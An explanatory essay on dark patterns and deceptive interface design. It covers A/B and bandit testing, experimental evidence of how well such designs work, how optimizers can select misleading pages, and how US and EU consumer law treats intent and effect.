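# Dark pattern enforcement and what it shows about manipulation found by optimizers

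## Dark patterns, A/B tests and the agencies that police them

A dark pattern is an interface design that leads people into choices they did not intend or would not make if properly informed. Dark patterns appear on shopping sites, in subscription services and games, on social networks, and in cookie notices. Regulators in the United States and Europe have brought cases against companies that use them. A few of the case files include the company's own experiments, which outsiders rarely see, in which staff compared a confusing screen with a clearer one to find out which earned more. These files are useful evidence beyond the cases themselves, because companies and their software constantly adjust what people see to raise some number, and some of the changes that raise it work by misleading people.

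The following invented examples illustrate several dark patterns. A ticket seller advertises a concert at $60 and adds a compulsory $15 fee on the last payment screen (a hidden price). A fitness app lets users subscribe in two taps but cancel only by telephone (obstructed cancellation). A pop-up offers a discount in return for an email address, and the only way to refuse is a small link reading "No thanks, I like paying full price" (a guilt-inducing decline link). A cookie notice has a bright "Accept all" button next to a refusal option in pale grey text (unequal buttons). An airline's checkout page has the travel insurance box already ticked (a preselected option). Not all of these involve a false statement. The ticket seller eventually discloses the fee, and the ticked box is clearly visible.

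The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 and set up a website, darkpatterns.org, to catalogue examples. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021), a review of the academic literature, includes work by Conti and Sobiesk that also dates from 2010, before the phrase had caught on. *SusBench* (2025), a test of how easily AI agents fall for dark patterns on web pages, recounts how researchers then produced a series of classifications, and how Gray and co-authors merged the main ones into a single three-level scheme. Many writers now prefer the term "deceptive design".

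Estimates of how common dark patterns are depend heavily on the definition. Di Geronimo and co-authors examined 240 popular mobile apps in 2020 and found at least one dark pattern in 95% of them, with an average of seven. But they counted any design that seemed to benefit the system instead of the user, a definition far broader than any law against deception. A free app that shows advertisements, for example, benefits its maker on nearly every screen. The 95% figure is therefore useful as a measure of common design practice but a poor estimate of how many apps break the law.

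### How companies test designs

Most large online businesses choose between designs by experiment. The basic tool is the A/B test, in which a company randomly shows users one of two versions of a page and compares the results on a metric it wants to raise, such as sign-ups, clicks or time spent.

Suppose 10,000 people see version A of a subscription page and another 10,000 see version B. Version A gets 400 sign-ups (4.0%) and version B gets 500 (5.0%). Chance alone would produce some gap between two random groups, and the standard error measures how large a gap to expect. With an average sign-up rate of 4.5%, the standard error is √(0.045 × 0.955 × 2/10,000), or about 0.29 percentage points. The observed gap of one percentage point is about 3.4 standard errors. If the two pages were equally effective, a gap that large would appear less than once in a thousand tests. The usual bar is about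 two standard errors, so the company adopts version B for everyone.

The calculation doesn't account for why people signed up. The hundred extra subscribers may have understood the offer better or may have missed the price.

An A/B test works well for comparing two versions of a page but poorly for comparing many, and the number of possible versions multiplies quickly when the headline, picture, button and other parts can all change. A multivariate test varies several parts at once and estimates the effect of each, sometimes including how pairs of parts interact. A bandit algorithm automatically shifts traffic towards the variants that are performing best. It is named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, because a gambler with a row of them has to divide coins between finding out which machine pays best and playing the best one found so far.

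In *An Efficient Bandit Algorithm for Realtime Multivariate Optimization*, Hill, Nassif and colleagues (2017) combined the two methods to test a message promoting one of Amazon's services. The message had five parts: a title, an image, a list of bullet points, an acceptance button and a "no-thank-you" link. The image came in three versions and every other part in two, which makes 48 possible layouts. For each visitor, the software picked a layout at random, giving each one a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best. It updated these estimates every night with the day's purchases, and by the ninth day it had settled on one layout. That layout sold 21% more than the median layout and 44% more than the worst, although all 48 advertised the same service. An ordinary randomized experiment on all 48 would have needed an estimated 66 days to detect a 5% difference.

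Nothing in the paper indicates that any of the 48 messages was misleading. The researchers suggest that the method may encourage "riskier and more creative approaches", because alternative wording is easy to write and the algorithm quickly drops messages that fail.

A current system at the retailer Target shows how the division of labour between staff and software has changed since. *Designing for the Next Click* (Rath, Stiegler and colleagues, 2026) describes a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from clicks what to show, taking the particular visitor and product into account. Staff selected 18 modules, such as a row of products that other shoppers viewed or a row of discounted alternatives. For each page view, the software scores every module by its predicted chance of a click, adds a bonus where that prediction is still uncertain, and displays the top seven in order of score. Its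 inputs include the product's category, price and brand group, and whether the visitor has recently looked at or bought something similar. A click counts as 1 and no click as 0. In a live trial of almost two weeks, click rates were 4.9% higher on the website and 2.4% higher in the app than with a fixed arrangement.

In a plain A/B test, people write both pages, choose the metric, read the result and decide whether to adopt the winner, so at least one person has seen and approved the finished page. Amazon's staff wrote the parts of a message, but the winning combination could be one that none of them had composed or even imagined. Target has no single winning page, because its software chooses an arrangement for each visitor. Eighteen modules in ordered rows of seven allow about 160 million arrangements, too many for anyone to review. People still decide which modules exist, what information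 the software may use and what counts as success. At Target, those decisions limited the system to harmless material (rows of recommended products), but Rath and colleagues expect later versions to arrange other parts of the page too, such as the "add to cart" button and the reviews.

All of these are optimizers in the sense that matters for the cases, because each tries variants and keeps those that score best on a metric, whether a person or a program makes the final choice.

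### Where dark patterns came from

Shops deceived customers long before the web. Some retail tricks are accepted, such as pricing an item at $9.99. Others are unlawful but seldom punished, such as a closing-down sale at a shop that is not closing. Still others, such as bait-and-switch car advertisements, do attract enforcement. Online, retail deception was combined with two newer practices.

One was behavioural economics. From the 1970s psychologists documented predictable errors in judgement. In one experiment, participants wrote down the last two digits of their social security number and then stated the most they would pay for a bottle of wine. Their bids varied about threefold with that number. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argued in their book *Nudge* that governments and employers should use such findings for people's own good. The favourite illustration is organ donation: in four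 European countries where donors had to opt in, between 4% and 28% of people consented, while in seven where the law presumed consent unless a person objected, the figure was between 86% and nearly 100%. Thaler and Sunstein gave little attention to what a business might do with a well-chosen default, and have since disowned the commercial uses, which they call "sludge".

The other was growth hacking, the start-up practice of combining design, programming and marketing to add users as fast as possible. The founding example is Hotmail, which in 1996 began adding a line to every outgoing message inviting the recipient to open a free account. Later efforts were more questionable. LinkedIn settled a class action over invitations it sent to users' contacts between 2011 and 2014 that appeared to come from the users themselves. As services ran out of new people to sign up, growth teams used the same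 techniques to get more money, data or attention from existing users.

The A/B test joined these strands by letting designers find out which version of a psychological tactic works best on a web page. People follow the crowd, for example, but a designer has to run a trial to learn whether "7 people are looking at this hotel right now" works better than the same message with the number three. Designers also have to test how long a countdown timer should be to make buyers hurry without making them panic. Researchers have found deceptive timers on 140 shopping sites, including one at the clothing retailer JustFab where the offer stayed open after the clock ran out. By 2009, testing extended to such small design choices that Douglas Bowman, a leading designer at Google, complained publicly about a team that was testing 41 shades of blue.

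### How well they work

For most of the 2010s, companies held the evidence that dark patterns change behaviour. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) reported the first public experiments to measure the effect across a range of designs. The researchers offered American adults a fictitious identity-theft protection service at the end of a survey. Participants believed that their own money was at stake until the researchers explained afterwards. One group saw a neutral choice between accepting and declining, and 11.3% accepted. A second group saw mild dark patterns, including a preselected "recommended" option and a request to give a reason for refusing, and 25.8% accepted. The third group had to go through several screens of warnings about identity theft before they could refuse, and then answer a confusingly worded question. In that group, 41.9% accepted. A follow-up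 experiment tested the designs separately and found that hidden information, trick questions and obstruction accounted for most of the effect. When dark patterns were used, the price of the service had little effect on whether people accepted.

In *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues used a mock video-streaming site in 2025 to test whether people who know about these tricks can protect themselves. More than 1,700 participants signed up, making six privacy choices along the way, and half were told to protect their privacy as far as possible, according to *Dark Patterns*, a University of Chicago Law School feature article on the project. The instruction helped somewhat, but obstruction, preselection, less visible options and repeated prompting all still led people in that half to give up data they were trying to keep.

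Survey participants may click more carelessly than customers do, so a field experiment is better evidence here. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) had 563 American internet users install a browser extension. It replaced websites' cookie notices with one of six designs, drawn at random for each site, and passed the user's choice on to the site when it could. On 20 sites that the researchers assigned, users rejected cookies 24% of the time when the notice showed all options. Moving "reject all" behind a settings menu cut that by 17.8 percentage points, or about three quarters. In a week of ordinary browsing, users rejected cookies less often to begin with (14%), and the same change cut rejection by 9.4 points. Colour and order had little effect. Putting "accept all" at the top added 3.8 points to acceptance in ordinary browsing, and greying out the alternatives as well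 had no detectable further effect.

If cookie notices are any guide, two of the five invented examples above, the telephone-only cancellation and the unequal buttons, differ greatly in effect, even though they look about equally objectionable. It would be hard to know that without running an experiment. Farronato and colleagues also found that more than 60% of people accepted all cookies when nothing steered them, so a high acceptance rate does not prove trickery.

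That last point is a problem for everything above except the streaming study. An experiment can show that a design raises sign-ups without showing that it manipulates people, because a clearer explanation or a better default can also raise sign-ups. In February 2026, Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues published a way to separate the two in *The transaction test*. Researchers first find out what a feature is worth to a person, then offer a choice in which one option is plainly worse by that person's own valuation, and count how often people pick it. In the main experiment, 7,430 people in six EU countries stated what data protection was worth to them in euros. They then chose between two entertainment packages, one of which sold their data to third parties in return for a discount €2.50 smaller than the value they had just stated. Participants earned more for choosing consistently, so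 nobody had a reason to take the discount.

On a neutral page, 38% of participants chose the wrong option, compared with 47% on a page with dark patterns. Hiding the information about data use had the largest effect, at 12 percentage points. Asking people to confirm or change their choice made no significant difference. Under time pressure, which the researchers used to imitate a vulnerable consumer, mistakes rose to 45% on the neutral page and 51% with dark patterns.

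In a second, smaller-scale market experiment, Bogliacino and colleagues used the same page design, with emotional wording and a coloured button, to promote two different packages. The design raised mistaken choices by 18 points when it promoted the data-selling package and lowered them by 15 when it promoted the package that protected data. Both versions changed behaviour by a similar amount, and both would have succeeded in an A/B test that counted purchases of the promoted package.

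The method requires a known value for each person, which researchers can assign or elicit in a laboratory but usually not on a live website. The 38% error rate on a plain page also suggests that the task itself was confusing. Still, the method measures what matters under consumer law, which company tests seldom do.

### Who enforces the rules

The main enforcer in the United States is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair or deceptive business practices. It can sue a company or settle through a consent order, which binds the company but usually contains no admission of wrongdoing. Its dark-pattern cases include a $245 million order against Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, over unwanted purchases. Another case, over Amazon Prime, ended in a $2.5 billion settlement, according to the University of Chicago's *Designed to Deceive*. State attorneys general also bring cases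 under state consumer law, alone or in groups. California, Colorado and Connecticut also have privacy laws against manipulating an interface to collect more data.

The European Union's newest powers belong to the European Commission, its executive, which supervises the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Article 25 of the act bans deceptive and manipulative interfaces. Before making a decision, the Commission may issue preliminary findings, which provisionally state that a company has breached the act. The company can then respond.

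National authorities do much of the older European enforcement work. Consumer agencies such as the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets apply the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority does similar work under British law. Data protection authorities deal with interfaces that extract consent. The French authority, the CNIL, fined Google €50 million over privacy information that users could reach only after five or six screens.

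## What it means for an optimizer to find a manipulative design

When the FTC held a workshop on dark patterns in 2021, it asked what role A/B tests had played in their development and spread. This is hard to answer partly because "a test found it" can describe very different events. A designer may have set out to hide a price and run a test only to see how well the trick worked. A team may have tried two reasonable-looking pages and adopted the more profitable one without asking why it won. Or software may have assembled a page that no employee had ever seen.

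Customers could see the same screen in each case, so looking at the screen won't settle which of these happened.

### Four questions and five cases

It helps to ask four questions about any design: who wrote it, why it was chosen, why it was kept, and who understood why it worked. The answers can differ. Suppose a designer in a hurry writes a vague button label, and a manager approves it because it fits on a phone screen. Two years later a test shows that a clearer label would reduce sign-ups by 8%, so the company keeps the vague one. The label was chosen for its length, but the company now keeps it because of the test result. Perhaps nobody understood that the label was confusing people before the test, but somebody probably did afterwards.

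Authorship, selection and retention together sort designs into five cases.

| Case | Who wrote it | What selected it | What keeps it in place | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned and untested | Staff | Someone's judgement | Habit or a further decision | Design documents or messages explaining the choice, and a complete experiment log with no test of it |
| Test-selected | Staff | A win in a test | Usually the same result | Results that predate the launch, and a decision that relies on them |
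| Test-retained | Staff | Anything | A test in which a clearer version lowered the metric | Results for the clearer version, and a decision to drop or reverse it because of them |
| Assembled by software | Staff wrote the parts, nobody wrote the page | The software's scores | Continued high scores | The list of parts, logs of the combinations shown, and no earlier human draft of the winning one |
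| Machine-generated | Software wrote the wording or layout itself | Software or staff | Software or staff | The instructions given to the software, its raw output, and the history of any edits |

"Planned" here means that people chose the design, whether or not they meant to mislead anyone. Dickinson (2026), in *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers*, warns that a complex development process can produce manipulative interfaces unintentionally. Hurwitz (2020), in *Designing a Pattern, Darkly*, suggests this can happen when a page laid out for desktop computers is awkward on a phone in ways that look deliberate.

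The last column requires evidence that outsiders rarely have. Luguri and Strahilevitz wrote that dark patterns are "presumably" spreading because companies' secret tests have shown them to maximize profit. That is a reasonable inference about the market, but it isn't enough to place any particular design in the test-selected row. A design may also have been tested even if no test was published, since companies seldom publish their tests.

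Keeping a confusing page after a clearer version loses a test usually implies more knowledge of the confusion than adopting a confusing page because it won. A page can win a test without anyone noticing that it is confusing. But if a clearer version lost, somebody had to write it, and people don't usually rewrite a page for clarity unless they suspect it is unclear.

Teams also differ in how well they understand why a design works, and the table leaves this out because it can vary within every row. A team may know only that version B wins, that customers are confused (from complaints or interviews), or exactly which words confuse them. Internal messages, support logs and user research can show how much a team knew. People disagree about how much this should matter. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, in its comment on the FTC's *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light* workshop, proposed that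 a design should count as a dark pattern only if there is "clear nefarious intent to mislead reasonable consumers" as well as likely harm. That threshold would exclude any design whose owners knew only that it had won. *Dark Patterns as Disloyal Design* instead places the wrong in self-dealing, in which a company uses its control of the design to profit at the expense of a vulnerable party. A regulator could apply that idea more easily to a page that nobody meant to be misleading.

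### How a metric picks the misleading page

Suppose some of the people who signed up in the subscription test described earlier misunderstood what they were agreeing to and thought, for example, that they were opening a free account.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-ups | 400 | 500 |
| Mistaken sign-ups | 20 | 150 |
| Informed sign-ups | 380 | 350 |

The company judges designs by total sign-ups, so it adopts B. But with B, sign-ups from people who understand the service fall by about 8%, while mistaken sign-ups rise more than sevenfold. To find this out, the company would have to ask new subscribers what they thought they had bought, or at least count how many cancelled as soon as the first charge appeared.

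### Pages that nobody designed

Suppose a subscription page has five elements: a headline, a picture, a price line, a button and a renewal notice. If staff write three options for each, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 possible pages. In general, N options in each of D positions give N^D layouts. Hill and colleagues set up the problem this way at Amazon.

A reviewer can read all 15 parts in a few minutes and may find nothing wrong with any of them. The headline "Your first month is free" is true, "Continue" is an ordinary button label, and the renewal notice in small type below the button discloses the terms. Together, these three could lead many people to believe that no charge will follow, even if the headline and notice would be harmless with a button reading "Start paid plan". If the confusion requires exactly those three options, it arises on nine of the 243 pages, because the picture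 and the price line can each be any of three options. When confusion raises sign-ups, software searching for sign-ups will tend to favour those nine pages.

Commercial software has searched much larger spaces than this. *Conversion Rate Optimization through Evolutionary Computation* (Miikkulainen, Iscoe and colleagues, 2017) describes Ascend, a product that evolves web pages. In its case study, designers for a site that connects people to online education programmes listed nine page elements with two to nine options each, giving 381,024 possible pages. The software began with 37 candidates, each differing from the existing page in one element, and showed them to real visitors. It discarded the weaker pages, made new ones by combining parts of the good ones, and occasionally changed a part at random. After 60 days and four generations, it had tried 111 pages, about 0.03% of the total. The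 best converted 8.22% of visitors, against 5.61% for the existing page, which people had already tuned by hand with standard testing tools. A separate A/B test confirmed most of the gain.

In the case study, software found a combination that its human users had not, though nothing suggests the design was deceptive. The winning pages had bright backgrounds and a white button with black text, and wording such as "Get Started" in place of "Request Info" added to the effect. Miikkulainen and colleagues say that designers have insight into individual options but that combinations are difficult to predict. After seeing the result, they attributed the winner's success to a background that drew attention to the form without competing with a blue banner.

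Whether an optimizer finds such a combination depends on how it searches as well as on the parts it has. The Taguchi method, a common shortcut in multivariate testing, tries only a balanced selection of pages, and *A Comparison of the Taguchi Method and Evolutionary Optimization in Multivariate Testing* (2018) points out that it can therefore miss interactions between elements. Amazon's algorithm estimates the effect of each part and each pair of parts, on the assumption that larger groups add little, so it could only approximate the effect of a confusion that depends on three parts. It searches by "hill climbing", which starts from a random layout and repeatedly switches one part to the best-scoring option until no single switch helps, then starts again from another layout. This saves time, but it may miss a better layout that differs by more than one part.

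### Willis's argument that optimizers will deceive

The legal scholar Lauren Willis, in *Deception by Design*, makes the general case. When deceiving consumers is profitable, she argues, business conduct designed by algorithms that optimize only for profit will "inevitably" deceive them, even if nobody at the company wants it to. The core of the argument can be set out as follows:

1. Deceiving customers is sometimes profitable.
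2. The algorithm's reward measures profit and nothing else.
3. A deceptive variant is among those the algorithm can reach.
4. Therefore the algorithm will choose a deceptive variant.

An optimizer will settle on a deceptive design only if that design is more profitable than every honest one within reach. If someone at the subscription company wrote a version C that explained the service so well that 520 people knowingly signed up, the same optimizer would abandon the deceptive version B. The search also has to be good enough to find the deceptive page, and the page will be used only if nobody vetoes it.

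With those additions, the conclusion is sound but conditional. "Inevitably" looks too strong for any single page but is easier to defend for a whole market. If only one optimization in a hundred ended on a deceptive design, the chance that a thousand independent ones would all avoid deceptive designs is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Willis is writing about business design in general, so the market-wide reading is probably fairer. The more interesting disagreements are about the premises.

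Customers who feel cheated cancel, demand refunds and warn their friends, so a company that considers what happens after the first sign-up might have no reason to prefer B. Hurwitz adds that design is one of the main things online firms compete on, and that few things drive customers away faster than an unfriendly interface.

In the subscription example, a long-run revenue metric favours the honest page, A, only if mistaken subscribers leave soon enough. Suppose the service costs $10 a month and an informed subscriber stays for a year. Switching from A to B loses 30 informed subscribers, worth 360 monthly payments, and gains 130 mistaken ones. If mistaken subscribers pay for two months before they notice and leave, A earns $46,000 and B earns $45,000. If they pay for four months, A earns $46,400 and B earns $48,000. The break-even point is about 2.8 months. These figures leave out refunds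 and lost goodwill, which favour A. But the company can also keep mistaken subscribers past the break-even point by making cancellation harder, and an optimizer that controlled both the sign-up and cancellation pages would be rewarded for doing so.

Reputation works only if customers realize that they have been tricked. Hurwitz observes that few people will bother to return a product for a $2 refund, even when the seller sent it in error or by fraud. He suggests that dark patterns are most effective where the stakes are low, and takes this as a reason for regulators to hold back. The same point also supports Willis's argument, because customers are least likely to notice or punish small losses spread over many people.

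Competition may even make matters worse. In *Digital Market Manipulation*, Calo (2014) recalls Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar's 1999 argument that if some firms exploit customers' predictable errors, firms that refuse to do so could lose business and leave the market. The argument is theoretical, and it is weaker where customers can recognize an honest seller and are willing to pay for honesty. Still, it is a reason not to assume that competition favours the clearer page.

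None of the systems described so far measures profit. Amazon's algorithm can use a click, a sign-up, a purchase or the amount spent as its reward. Target's uses clicks, and Ascend uses conversions.

Willis's argument still applies to most of these measures, because they are narrower than profit and leave out even the costs that deception imposes on the company. A system that counts sign-ups will select B even if all 150 mistaken subscribers get refunds the next day. Retention, which Miikkulainen and colleagues mention as another possible target, rises when people can't find the cancel button. A metric avoids the argument only if it tracks what customers understand, and Willis's proposals would give companies a reason to adopt such a metric.

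Software that chooses among parts written by people cannot invent a false price or a fake deadline. Miikkulainen and colleagues complain that designers used to A/B testing tend to minimize the number of elements and options, which gives the software little room to explore. A company worried about deception might regard that habit as a safeguard.

Having people draw up the list of options is only a partial safeguard. Every part of the nine misleading pages above is acceptable on its own, and that example has only five elements. People also write options with the metric in mind, so the list may include a misleading one from the start. When software writes the wording itself, as in experiments researchers have begun to run on AI models, nobody draws up a list.

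Rath and colleagues describe Target's system as one that preserves "human control over design intent", which is accurate for the parts of a page. Whether people also control the whole page depends on how many pages the optimizer leaves for them to review. At a minute each, one person could review 243 pages in about four hours, but 381,024 would take more than three years of full working days. Ascend delivers only one winning page or a handful, which a person can easily review. The objection to Willis that a person would stop a manipulative design is therefore serious wherever an optimizer settles on a single winner, but much weaker where, as at Target, software arranges the page afresh for each visitor.

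Even when there is only one winning design to review, the reviewer has to notice that it confuses users, though he or she already knows the offer and isn't confused. The reviewer must then be willing to give up the extra sign-ups. Miikkulainen and colleagues report that designers are often eager to adopt the software's improvements after only a couple of generations. People also review test-retained designs, and they keep them after comparing them with something clearer. If staff overrule the metric only when doing so loses no sign-ups, their review adds little to what the software would have done alone.

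### Choices arranged for each person

Willis considers only deception, which requires a false belief. Susser's 2019 conference paper *Invisible Influence* covers something broader. It starts with the cafeteria in Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge*, where people tend to take whatever food is at eye level, so the manager can influence what they eat by rearranging the shelves. Thaler and Sunstein call such a setting a "choice architecture". Susser asks what would happen if the cafeteria rearranged itself for every person who walked in. Websites and apps can do this using what they know about each user, and he calls the result an adaptive choice architecture.

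For Susser, manipulation is hidden influence on a person's decisions. It stays hidden partly because people who are used to a tool stop noticing it and focus on the task. Someone scrolling through an app sees restaurants or messages and doesn't think about why they appear in that order. Susser sees the basic harm as one to autonomy, because people act for reasons they don't understand and so can't endorse. They often lose money or end up worse off in other ways as a result.

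One of his examples, which he takes from Calo and Alex Rosenblat, shows how this can happen without a plainly false statement. Uber at first showed its drivers a coloured map of demand with the exact extra pay on offer in each area. In October 2015 it removed the figures but kept the colours. Drivers who had learned to follow the colours were then travelling towards extra pay without a precise figure or a guarantee. In another example, a fitness app responded to a day of little walking with a list of healthy habits, one of which was an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme.

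In Susser's account, however, companies decided what to show and software delivered it, so these cases illustrate the harm he has in mind better than they illustrate discovery by an algorithm. Personalization gives an optimizer many more options to search. If the software choosing among the 243 pages distinguishes just three groups of visitors, it can assign pages to groups in 243³ ways, or about 14 million. A page that confuses only people who are tired or short of money can perform best in that group while the company-wide average still looks good, and a reviewer who opens the site from the office may never see it. Calo predicted that companies would "uncover, and even trigger, consumer frailty at an individual level", and imagined a doughnut shop texting a dieter at the moment of weakest resolve. The optimizer in such a case would need only a record of when people bought doughnuts, not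 a theory of willpower.

Susser's definition is a poor test for sorting lawful pages from unlawful ones. Hidden influence in his sense is present in almost any interface that people use without thinking, including many that help them, and he leaves open whether influence that benefits a person is wrong. He is more useful on responsibility. Large teams build these systems, so possibly no single person feels answerable for what the systems do to users, a difficulty known as the "problem of many hands". He asks for interfaces that sometimes reveal how they steer people, full disclosure of a system's purposes and mechanisms, and a strict duty to serve users' interests. Disclosing the mechanism is difficult when an optimizer found the design, because a company that knows only that the design outperformed the alternatives cannot explain why it works.

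### The case for existing law and markets

Hurwitz is sceptical of new rules but doesn't deny that firms abuse design. He argues that design is hard. The parts of a software system interact, and doubling them from five to ten can multiply the possible interactions more than 30,000 times. He thinks some apparent dark patterns are "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen eventually in any sufficiently complex and tightly connected system. People are also hard to predict. When the British government tried several messages to encourage organ donation, one with a photograph reduced registrations.

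Unpredictability is a good defence for a designer who writes a confusing page, but a poor one for a company that has tested it. Officials learned from the organ-donation trial that their intuition about the photograph was wrong, and they could then drop the photograph. A company can correct its designs in the same way after a commercial test. Once it knows that design B gets a hundred more sign-ups than design A, it has both the means and a reason to find out who those hundred people are. Unpredictability is therefore a weaker excuse for a design chosen by a test than for an untested one, and hardly an excuse at all for a design the company keeps after seeing the results.

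Hurwitz's evidence that markets are responding is mixed. Browser makers learned to block pop-up windows, and Google banned advertisers that used "pop-under" ads, which open behind the page. But everyone could see those nuisances, and a browser can't detect that a subscriber has misunderstood the price. Hurwitz also reports that 27 of the first 30 Google results for "dark patterns" condemned their use to trick people, but what designers say in public is little evidence of which pages win tests.

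His legal argument is stronger. He argues that the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices already covers most of the egregious designs. The agency's later settlements with Epic Games and Amazon rested on statutes that were in force when he wrote. Willis agrees that deception is already illegal, but she worries about proving it when machines design the pages.

Hurwitz would also let companies defend a design with documents, written at the time of the decision, showing that they had users' interests in mind. Such records would make it much easier to tell whether a design was planned or was selected or kept because of test results. But when software assembled the page, the only recorded reason for the design may be its score.

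## Intent, knowledge and effect in consumer law

A company can break consumer law with a page that nobody meant to be misleading. In the United States and the European Union, most of the relevant rules depend on how a design is likely to affect its users, regardless of who or what chose it. Intent and knowledge matter mainly when a regulator seeks money, and as evidence of the design's effects.

### Deception and unfairness in US federal law

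Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the FTC applies a separate test to each. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances about something material, meaning something likely to affect their choice. The test does not consider what the company knew or intended. Willis notes that most state laws on deceptive practices don't require intent to mislead either, partly because intent is hard to prove.

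Version B of the subscription page produced 150 mistaken sign-ups out of 500. The FTC would have to show that reasonable people were likely to misunderstand the offer, but not that most would, because its policy statement treats a practice that misleads a significant minority as deceptive. Version A also confused people, but only 20 out of 400, and a regulator would struggle to attribute their confusion to the page. It would make no difference whether a designer, a test or a bandit algorithm selected version B.

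Dickinson (2025) points out in *Consumer Rights and Algorithms* that American and European law both pair the ban on deception with an expectation that buyers will look after their own interests. The tests for deception therefore refer to a "reasonable" or "average" consumer. The company could argue that anyone could have read the renewal notice, and a court would have to decide how much reading to expect from someone signing up on a phone.

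A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. This test can cover designs that give nobody a false belief, such as a cancellation process that wears people down. The FTC also counts a small loss to many people as substantial, which weakens Hurwitz's argument for restraint where the stakes are low. If a harder cancellation page keeps 10,000 people paying $10 for one unwanted month, the injury is $100,000. A company that has tested an easier page and dropped it is in a particularly weak position, because it could have built that page and its own results show roughly how many people the harder one kept from cancelling.

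### When the FTC has to prove knowledge

When the FTC wins under Section 5 alone, it usually gets an order to stop the practice but no fine. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not use its usual route to federal court to recover customers' money. It can still seek redress after completing an administrative case, but only if it convinces a court that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent.

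Civil penalties generally require the breach of a specific rule or an earlier order. The 2010 Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) counts as a rule for this purpose. It covers online negative options, offers that treat silence or a failure to cancel as consent to further charges. Sellers must disclose the terms clearly before taking billing details, obtain the customer's express informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. A seller can break these requirements without bad intent. In September 2025, a federal judge found that Amazon had broken them by taking Prime customers' billing details before disclosing the terms. To collect a penalty, however, the FTC must also prove "actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances" that the practice was unfair or deceptive and that the rule prohibited it.

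The maximum penalty is more than $50,000 per violation. If a court counted each of the 150 mistaken sign-ups as a violation, the maximum would exceed $7.5 million. The page earned $1,600 more than the honest one, even when mistaken subscribers stayed for four months. Judges set the actual penalty and must consider, among other factors, how culpable the company was.

A team can know that a page won a test without knowing that it deceives people. If the subscription team saw only that the winning page got 500 sign-ups and the other got 400, it could plausibly deny knowing about any deception. The denial would be harder to believe if the support desk was receiving complaints about unexpected charges, and harder still if the team had written a clearer page and dropped it for getting fewer sign-ups. The words "fairly implied" let the FTC argue from facts like these even if it has no incriminating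 email.

### California's test for privacy choices

California's privacy law defines a dark pattern as an interface with the "substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decision-making or choice" (wording from Rijo, 2026, *Explaining dark pattern*). Agreement obtained through such an interface does not count as consent. Colorado and Connecticut use the same definition. A company that relied on a misleading consent screen may never have had permission to use the data, which is a different consequence from a fine.

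Under the regulations that California's privacy agency adopted in 2023, a company's intent is a factor in whether an interface is a dark pattern, but it doesn't settle the matter. An interface may be a dark pattern even if the company meant no harm, provided that the company knows of the harm and does not fix it. Deliberate ignorance of the harm may also count against the company.

The second of those rules fits almost exactly a design that a company keeps because it tested well. The third could apply to a company that constantly tests sign-up rates but deliberately avoids finding out what people think they have agreed to. Both cover only privacy choices, so they would not help a subscriber who misread a price.

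### European consumer law and the Digital Services Act

The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices covers most selling to consumers. It prohibits misleading and aggressive practices, and a general clause prohibits conduct that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. Article 11 lets authorities and courts stop a practice without proof of loss, intention or negligence. A regulator also doesn't have to establish that a design is a "dark pattern". According to the Commission's guidance, quoted in Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked*, the directive applies to unfair practices "regardless of their classification".

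The regulator also does not need to show that anyone changed their behaviour. Under the case law, as summarized in the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a practice only has to be likely to affect the average consumer's decision. Accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts that decision. The average-consumer test is not statistical, so a regulator need not prove that a particular percentage of customers were misled by the design. In a 2024 judgment, *Compass Banca*, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair even an average consumer's decisions. Testing is good at finding designs that exploit predictable errors, and this judgment makes those designs easier to challenge.

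Article 25 of the DSA prohibits online platforms from designing, organizing or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. "Organizing" and "operating" seem broad enough to include a page that software arranges. The phrase "dark patterns" appears only in recital 67, part of the explanatory text before the articles. That recital describes practices that distort choices "either on purpose or in effect". According to Rijo, its examples include repeatedly asking users to reconsider a choice, making cancellation more cumbersome than sign-up, and using defaults that are very difficult to change.

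Dickinson objects that Article 25 goes beyond deception and can catch truthful offers that are merely very persuasive. This is a real worry for anyone who runs A/B tests, since the winning page is by definition the more persuasive one. But a higher sign-up rate alone wouldn't establish a breach, because a persuasive design can reduce mistakes as well as cause them, as the market experiment by Bogliacino and colleagues showed. A regulator would need evidence about how well people were able to choose.

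The article also has a large exception for practices that the 2005 directive or the EU's data protection regulation (the GDPR) covers, so Rijo calls the article "residual". The directive covers most selling and the GDPR covers most consent screens, so the article clearly applies to only a narrower set of choices, such as how easily a user can report illegal content. How much further it reaches depends on whether "covered" means every practice within the scope of those laws or only the practices they prohibit. The Commission may issue guidelines on particular designs but had not done so by July 2025, according to the Osborne Clarke analysis that Rijo cites. A company selling subscriptions on its own website is usually not an online platform, so the 2005 directive would govern version B.

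### Manipulation that an AI system learns by itself

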